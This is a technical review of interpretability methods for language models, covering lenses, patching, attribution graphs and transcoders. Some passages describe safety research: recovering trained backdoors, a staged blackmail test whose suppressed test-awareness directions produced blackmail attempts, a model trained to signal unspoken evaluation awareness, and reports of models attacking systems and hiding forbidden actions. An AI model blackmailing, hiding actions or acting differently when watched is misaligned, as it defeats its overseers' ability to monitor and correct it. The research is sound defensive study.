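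In the smallest model of each type that the developers tested, the R-lens found intermediate words no better than the J-lens. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The developers don't explain this pattern. If errors accumulate with depth, a correction should matter more in deeper models, but the larger models also differ in other ways.

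These results make it very likely that the early layers contain something readable. In the developers' tests, simple classifiers could also identify facts such as an athlete's sport from early layers, and the R-lens came much closer than the J-lens to matching the classifiers. But the early words are often closely associated with the token itself, as "Japan" is with "sushi", and a model could look those up without reasoning. The jump at layer 38 may still mark a real change in what the model does with such words, even if they are present much earlier.

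### The J++ lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attack the noise from another side. Some positions in a text have very noisy gradients, and a plain average counts them as much as any other. Their J++ lens first sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, eight of them in the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe. It averages the Jacobians within each cluster and then combines the results with learned weights:

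$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The J-lens is the case in which each weight equals the cluster's share of the positions. The learned weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the backward pass of the R-lens and filters out spurious words. The result is again one matrix per layer.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate words more reliably than either earlier lens, though their short summary gives no figures. One would expect some improvement on such tests, because the weights are fitted on questions with known intermediate words.

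Petrowitsch and colleagues provide a more independent test. They trained backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, such as steering answers towards a certain topic, that a secret trigger switches on. They subtracted the original weights from the altered ones, extracted the main directions of the change and turned these into words. With the J++ lens, a word for the hidden behaviour was among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This word ranked higher than it did with the logit lens in all 12 settings, and higher than it did with the J-lens in 11.

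The plain J-lens often improved the ranking within single layers but not the overall ranking across layers, because it moved the same irrelevant words up in many layers. When the researchers compared activations instead of weights, both newer lenses gave mixed results.

### Common words and a failed replication

Any score based on a word's rank is less reliable when the lens keeps returning the same irrelevant words. A lens that always ranks commas and "the" near the top will often seem to have predicted the next token, because the next token is often a comma or "the".

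A self-described beginner ran into this problem while trying to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At the final step, both the J-lens and the logit lens add a constant to each word's score, and this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the log of the word's frequency. Removing it made both lenses look far worse. At the first layer, the median rank of the correct next token went from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A variant of the J-lens that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix entries seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top words over 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all of them filler.

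On the replication's main score, which was how well each lens predicted the model's next token, the ordinary J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at this task through most of Claude's layers, and the replication did not test whether it could find intermediate words. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The first fit used only 30 text sequences, though a second with 150 gave the same result.

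Two of its findings are harder to dismiss. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens two to five places ahead, even though its average includes effects on later positions. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each text out of the average improved its typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Massive activations usually occur at the first token, so a few unusual positions can spoil the whole matrix.

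The invited review describes a more successful replication. The reviewer and two students reproduced many of the experiments using only 25 prompts on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model about 200 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their results depend on model size.

### Using the J-lens as a detector

These lenses could expose what a model has detected but not mentioned in its output. Safety tests, for example, are less informative if a model detects that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-lens while Sonnet 4.5 processed a staged scenario about blackmail. When they removed the directions for a list of such words, the share of runs in which the model described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

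The review cautions that removing the directions may change the model's behavior simply by stopping it from writing words like "test" in its reasoning, since what it writes affects what it does next. Banning those words from its output might have much the same effect.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a harder test with a known answer. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. With the J-lens, they added up the probabilities it gave to words about testing and, in some versions, subtracted those of words about real use. They fitted the lens on the original model, before it was trained to use the symbol.

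The scores below are the chance that a run with the symbol ranks above a run without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Prompts | Anthropic's readout | Best of 22 J-lens readouts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with users) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Even 0.717 is too low to rely on, and it is probably inflated, because the best readout was picked using the same data. The BBH results are also doubtful, because whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol almost perfectly, with a score of 0.973. Without BBH, the median for the best readout drops to 0.657.

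The other methods did no better. The best simple classifier had a median of 0.661, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations had 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues also found that the symbol correlated much more closely with the format of a question, such as multiple choice, than with any suspicion about the user's intent. A model might recognise a familiar format as automatically as it continues a Spanish passage, without using the directions that the J-lens reads. The study is therefore better evidence of how well the lens works as an alarm than of how well it reveals reasoning steps.

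The review recommends using the J-lens to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour, to be checked by other means. This seems right, since the swaps show that the lens's words often affect the model's behaviour, but a list of words can't show which ones do so in a given case.

### Do the coordinates really change?

Every lens after the logit lens is based on the assumption that the middle layers store concepts in different directions from the output. Some evidence suggests that these directions are more stable across layers. An analysis of activation signs represented each feature as a pattern of pluses and minuses over the numbers in the residual stream. Up to 20% of features matched the output weights of a single MLP neuron on more than 70% of these signs, and no random control did. Taking a vote on each sign across groups of 200 neurons reproduced 99.9% of the patterns. This suggests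 that neurons write along the stream's own axes rather than in directions that can vary freely from layer to layer.

This fits with Sun, Pickett and colleagues' finding that models still work fairly well when their middle layers are reordered, which would be surprising if each layer used its own coordinates. It also fits with the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to the stream without rotating the stream.

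But a pattern's meaning can change between layers even if the axes stay fixed. In the example of tea and coffee, both words lie exactly along an axis, at the middle layer and at the output, and the logit lens still gives the wrong word. The later layers can produce the quarter turn purely by addition, adding (−4, 2) when they read (3, 1). The logit lens needs the same pattern to stand for the same word at every depth, and neurons that write along the axes could still violate this.

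Gurnee and colleagues measured the angle between each word's J-lens vector and its direction at the output. The average cosine similarity was near zero before layer 33, rose to about 0.7 shortly before layer 60 and approached 1 at the end of the network. The logit lens's assumption is therefore roughly right for the second half of the network, which explains why the lens remains so useful there. The low values in the early layers are less reliable because the J-lens is noisy there. Repeating the comparison with R-lens vectors would show how much of the apparent change of coordinates is an artefact of the gradients.

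### From words to sentences

All these lenses can show only single entries from the model's vocabulary. In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, including long ones, by averaging activations from passages that each word would naturally continue. It showed "blackmail" in full. Swapping its Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors made the model give the composer's nationality as German instead of Russian. Swapping the vectors for the first fragments of their names did not. However, the template lens sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its words in advance.

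The vocabulary also affects which concepts can appear. Qwen's includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. The reviewer's team found that one such token, which means "what does it mean", kept appearing on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse without context. Pushing activations away from this and similar phrases made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was given. An English vocabulary has no single token for this phrase, so the same lens could easily miss a similar state in a model that uses one.

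Even a complete vocabulary would not show how the words relate to each other. We can't tell from a list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" whether the model has computed that spiders have eight legs or is still computing how many they have.

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences. They work like sparse autoencoders, except that the intermediate representation is text. One model writes a description of the activation, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label what the activations mean.

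Gurnee and colleagues consider such methods more expressive than the J-lens, but think they require much more compute and are more likely to produce false claims. A description that conveys the right general subject could include a false detail with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. According to the review, the evidence that these autoencoders detect a model's awareness of being tested was also not fully convincing. The review rated the J-lens as comparable to them in some auditing tasks, but much worse at finding the causes of reward hacking and unexpected switches of language.

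A researcher could use the second half of the autoencoder to check a description. They could change one phrase, for example from "spider" to "ant", convert both versions back into activations and add the difference to the model's residual stream. If the answer changes from eight legs to six, the phrase described something the model was using.

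## Tracing routes between components and features

The lenses list words at each layer but don't show which earlier token or layer those words came from. A display that shows this needs edges, which link earlier parts of the network to later ones and each have a strength. Attention weights are the easiest edges to obtain because a transformer already computes them.

### Attention maps and attention rollout

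Each head in an attention layer computes its own weights. An attention map is a heatmap of one head's weights, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. Every row sums to 1. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads produces 5,120 such maps for a single prompt. Maps from later layers are also harder to interpret. By layer 40, the vector at each position contains information from many other tokens, so a bright cell in the column for "Paris" doesn't show that the head used the word "Paris".

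Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, combines all the layers into one map. It averages the heads of layer $\ell$ into a matrix $A_\ell$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

$$R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2\,\tilde{A}_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_\ell + I\right)$$

Row $i$ of $R$ estimates how much each input token contributes to position $i$ after the last layer.

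Suppose a prompt has two tokens and every layer has the same weights. In a model like BERT, where tokens can attend in both directions, let each token give 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to the other. The rows of $\tilde{A}$ are then (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). In a model like GPT-2, the first token can attend only to itself. If the second token splits its attention equally, its row is (0.25, 0.75). Multiplying these matrices gives the following weights for the second token's own input:

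| Layers | Attention in both directions | Attention to earlier tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.501 | 0.03 |

With attention in both directions, the map flattens until every token seems to depend equally on every other. In the GPT-2 case, weight accumulates on the first token, because any weight that reaches it stays there. This is especially misleading in language models, where the first token often attracts attention through massive activations that carry almost no information about the text.

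Rollout also ignores the MLPs and the content that attention moves. If a head attends strongly to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it moves almost nothing, but rollout still counts the full attention weight. The factor of ½ gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, although late layers of a pre-norm model add little relative to the size of the residual stream. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) notes that rollout also assumes information is conserved from layer to layer.

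*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a modified rollout to find which part of a photograph each image token represents. The modified rollout multiplied only some of the last layers and kept only the heads with the most concentrated attention. Both changes should reduce the flattening, but the maps still sometimes failed to pick out the relevant region.

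### Swapping one activation between two runs

Activation patching tests a component by changing it. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used sentences of the form "When Bob and Alice went to the shop, Bob gave a book to", which should end with "Alice". The second prompt swaps the names, so that it should end with "Bob". The output measure $\mathcal{L}$ is the score for "Alice" minus the score for "Bob". For a component $n$, an original prompt $x$ and a second prompt $x'$, the effect is

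$$c(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

If "Alice" leads by 3 in the original run and trails by 1 after the swap, the effect is −4, so the activation evidently helped determine which name the model predicted. The result depends on the choice of second prompt. Components that detect that the next word should be a name have nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching them has little effect.

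Researchers usually plot these effects as a heatmap, with layers on one axis and positions on the other. For an 80-layer model and a 20-token prompt, testing the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every layer and position takes 80 × 3 × 20 = 4,800 forward passes per pair of prompts. Testing single units would take millions. Testing edges takes even more computation, because the researcher has to pass the change from one component to a single later one while holding everything else fixed. The attention and MLP blocks of 80 layers form 12,720 pairs, before counting positions.

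### The gradient shortcut and why it errs

In 2022, Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output measure:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial n}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. But it assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the original activation and its replacement, and the two can be much too far apart for that to hold.

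Nanda found the estimates particularly poor in the residual stream, which has large activations and passes through normalisation. A small example shows how normalisation causes errors. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, normalisation divides them by the vector's length, and the output is the first of the normalised numbers. The stream is (3, 4) for the original prompt and (4, −3) for the second. Both vectors have length 5, so patching raises the output from 0.6 to 0.8, an effect of 0.2. The gradient at (3, 4) is (0.128, −0.096). Its dot product with the change, (1, −7), gives an estimated effect of 0.8, four times the true effect.

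Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same formula but computes the gradient with relevance rules. For normalisation, the rule treats the length of 5 as a constant, so the coefficients are (0.2, 0) and the estimate is 0.2, which is exactly right. If the second vector were (8, −6), the true effect would still be 0.2, but the estimate would be 1. RelP should therefore work best when the two prompts produce vectors of similar length, as prompts that differ only in the order of two names probably do.

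Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts with true activation patching on 100 pairs of such prompts. The table shows the correlations for six of their eight models, where AtP stands for attribution patching.

| | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: AtP | Attention: RelP | MLP: AtP | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
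| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP was more accurate in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. GPT-2 has no gates, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so the improvement in that model must come from the rules for normalisation and the activation function.

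The errors of attribution patching don't grow steadily with depth. Its MLP correlations are 0.20, 0.55 and 0.01 for GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, which have 12, 24 and 36 layers. However, both attribution patching and RelP did badly on the largest model, Qwen2-7B. RelP's correlation for the residual stream was 0.55, so its estimates account for only about 30% of the variation in the true effects. The table covers only one kind of sentence, and the models in use in 2026 are far larger than those tested.

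RelP can also rank the features of sparse autoencoders. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, by keeping only the highest-ranked components and setting the rest to their average values. About 100 features preserved most of the model's performance, whereas preserving half of it took roughly 1,500 single units. RelP's selections did about as well as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps, with a fraction of the computation. But when the researchers removed the part of the residual stream that the autoencoders did not reconstruct, performance collapsed.

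### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to show which features activate which others for one output token on one prompt. A ranking of features doesn't show this. MLPs are the main obstacle the method works around, because the effect of one feature on another through an MLP depends on which units are active.

1. **Train transcoders.** A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Its features can therefore stand in for the MLP. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream $x^k$ at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

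$$a^k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^k_{\text{enc}}\,x^k\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^k$$

Here $a^k$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero.

2. **Run the prompt and freeze the rest.** The program records every attention weight and every normalisation denominator, and treats them as constants. It also adds an error node wherever the transcoders' prediction differs from the MLP's real output. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.

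3. **Compute the edges.** Only additions and multiplications by constants now lie between two features, so each feature's effect on a later feature's input is proportional to its activation. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$, where a backward pass through the frozen network gives $w_{s\to t}$.

4. **Prune the graph.** The program removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

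5. **Label and group what is left.** Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature, give it a name, and merge features with similar roles into "supernodes".

Suppose one source feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.25, and an error node contributes 0.3. The edges are then 2, −0.5 and 0.3, and they sum to the target's input, 1.8. The edges are exact and lack the noise of ordinary gradients, but only because the method leaves out the operations that make gradients unreliable.

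To decide what to prune, the program ignores the signs and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The three edges become 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11. If the target in turn supplies half the input of the output node, the path from the first source is worth 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.36. Adding up all paths of every length gives

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ now holds the scaled edges and $B$ the total influence of each node on each other node.

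Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. About 88 features were active per token in the research model and 235 in Haiku. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning usually removed nine tenths of the nodes and reduced the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

The cross-layer design matters mainly because it shortens paths through the graph. With separate transcoders for each layer, a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this path to features in layer 1 that write to many layers, and the average path length for a prompt of this kind fell from 3.7 to 2.3. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it may hide real steps, since it omits the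 repeated activation between Copenhagen and Denmark features that appeared in the longer one.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In one published graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the two numbers feed into parallel routes that compute the answer at different precisions.

On one route, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature that is active only when both are present, and that feature activates features for sums that end in 5. On another route, features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for sums of about 92. A third route works at an intermediate precision. The routes meet in features for sums that end in 95, which promote the answer, 95.

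The intermediate feature for "6 plus 9" may look unnecessary, but no feature could detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature adds a contribution $p(a)$ from the first number and $q(b)$ from the second, and fires when the total is positive. For the four sums below,

$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

If the feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general detector for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an intermediate step.

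Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit route and left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the exact numbers are weaker evidence than the separation of the routes.

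Even here, the researchers first mislabeled the "6 plus 9" feature as detecting sums ending in 5, when they had looked only at ordinary text examples. They discovered the mistake only because they could plot the feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and such an exhaustive plot is impossible for most subjects.

### A replication on a known mechanism

Michael Hanna and colleagues had already worked out part of the arithmetic GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP units that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests whether an attribution graph leads to the same mechanism.

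Goodfire's researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with 589,824 features and built a graph for the sentence about 1711. The graph's strongest routes ran from the "11" to the final position, as they should. Many features there activated just before the larger numbers in a list, including prices, percentages and one date in Roman numerals. Others responded to whether a number was odd or even, which the researchers had not expected.

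They then tried about a hundred starting years and measured how each feature affected the score of every possible end year. The units that Hanna and colleagues found adjust to the starting year, but one of the most influential features did not. It favoured years above 60 whatever the input, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14.

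The graph therefore included relevant parts but represented the mechanism differently. One likely reason is that Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt. A feature that favours large numbers is useful after 1711 but would be harmful after 1790, so a graph for another year might consist of different features. The transcoders may also have divided one general mechanism into many narrow ones. The graph could still be correct for 1711 in either case, but it would be misleading as a general description of how the model compares years.

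### Graphs for images and text

Yang and colleagues extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer open model that accepts images as well as text. They trained a separate transcoder for each layer, which took about 60 hours on eight H100 chips. Producing a graph for a simple question about an image then takes 20 minutes on one H100. Interpreting the graph requires finding the images and texts that activate its roughly 1,000 features, which takes another 20 hours of H100 time, and then naming and grouping the features by hand.

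In one graph, a picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, though no shuttle appeared in either the picture or the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the Mars features and activated Earth features, later features and the output switched to Earth. Features that combined what something looks like with what it means appeared only from about layer 20 onward.

Yang and colleagues also traced a common mistake, in which a model counts five fingers on a hand that has six. Features for hands strongly activated the route to "five" and outweighed the features for the digit 6. This account is plausible, but they judged the results of their interventions by inspection. They also ran the interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the experiments are better evidence about that version than about Gemma itself.

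### Making the links sparse as well

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders keep the number of active features small, but not the number of links between them. If 32 features are active on each side of an MLP, all 32 × 32 = 1,024 links may matter. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a penalty on the links. It trains two autoencoders together, one on the MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$, and each keeps only its $k$ largest activations. The quantity to minimise is

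$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|J_{ij}\right|$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the gradient of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$. Training therefore favours features that preserve the activations and also depend on only a few others. With 10,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian would have 100 million entries, but at most $k^2$ of them can be non-zero for any one token, which makes the penalty affordable.

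Unlike a transcoder, which replaces the MLP, this method keeps it and looks for features that make its calculation simple. Like a saliency map, the Jacobian can miss an input whose effect has saturated. The method also covers one MLP at a time, so it can't trace routes through attention.

### Unexplained error and missing attention

When Ameisen and colleagues used the transcoders without error nodes, the 18-layer model's top choice for the next token stayed the same only half the time. They tested tokens that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Error nodes restore the correct output, but the graph doesn't show where they come from. For a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

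Frozen attention is a more fundamental problem. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer "Sally", but not that attention found this word because it came after "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Retrieving the right item from a long text depends heavily on attention, so this gap probably matters more in longer prompts.

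The graphs also show only active features. Claude has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but the graph omits them because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan and the fictional Michael Batkin to find these features.

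Within these limits, the edges are moderately accurate. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. One layer after a change, the frozen substitute and the real model responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Their responses then diverged further from layer to layer, especially in size. Larger sets of features reconstructed the activations more accurately but increased this divergence. Long routes through a deep model are therefore the least reliable part of the display.

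Cammarata would instead trace circuits through a model's own units. Ameisen and colleagues tried something similar as a baseline, using only units with activations above a threshold. Transcoders did substantially better on their measures of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. But both models they tested predate Cammarata's recent results, so the comparison may differ for newer models.

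### Beyond one prompt

The size of the graphs limits how many anyone can read. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27, but this lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. The score measures how much of the input to important nodes doesn't come from error nodes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software that builds graphs for popular open models, so producing graphs is no longer the main difficulty.

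Graphs from different prompts are also hard to combine, because the same behaviour can involve different features each time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Another approach is to ignore prompts and compute the fixed weight between every pair of features, but two features that are never active together can have a large weight that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Weighting each link by how often its features are active together removes many of these, but it also removes links where one feature reliably keeps another inactive.

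In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare the shapes of many graphs instead of reading each one. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model questions along with retrieved documents, and built graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of three question sets. To make the graphs comparable, they merged all features at each token into one node. Correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and relied more on layers 8 to 18. In wrong answers, more activity was in early layers, and influence was concentrated on a few tokens.

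Guo and colleagues interpret this as a difference between deeper and shallower reasoning. It could also partly reflect differences between the questions. Those the model gets wrong are probably harder or have less helpful documents, and such questions may produce different graphs even when the model answers them correctly. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would help to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the question.

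Long answers are harder to trace because an attribution graph explains only one output token, and a chain of reasoning may have thousands. Walker and Ewetz use the term "attribution graph" for a different graph, whose nodes are the words of the prompt and the answer. Any attribution method can supply the edges, and the matrix formula above then sums the influence over all paths. The result shows how an early sentence in the reasoning affects a later one, but not the layers or features in between.

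### A change of priorities at Anthropic

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Attribution graphs came from that aim. The team now focuses on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

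Lindsey attributes the change mainly to what safety work now needs. One concern is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other concern is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

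Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

Neither decision shows that attribution graphs are inaccurate, but both affect where they are likely to be useful. A monitor has to check activations while a model is running, and a graph that takes minutes to compute and hours to interpret is far too slow. A reading from the Jacobian lens is much quicker. Graphs are better suited to investigating a single incident, where the prompt is known and people can spend days on it, provided the decisive step didn't depend on where the model directed its attention.
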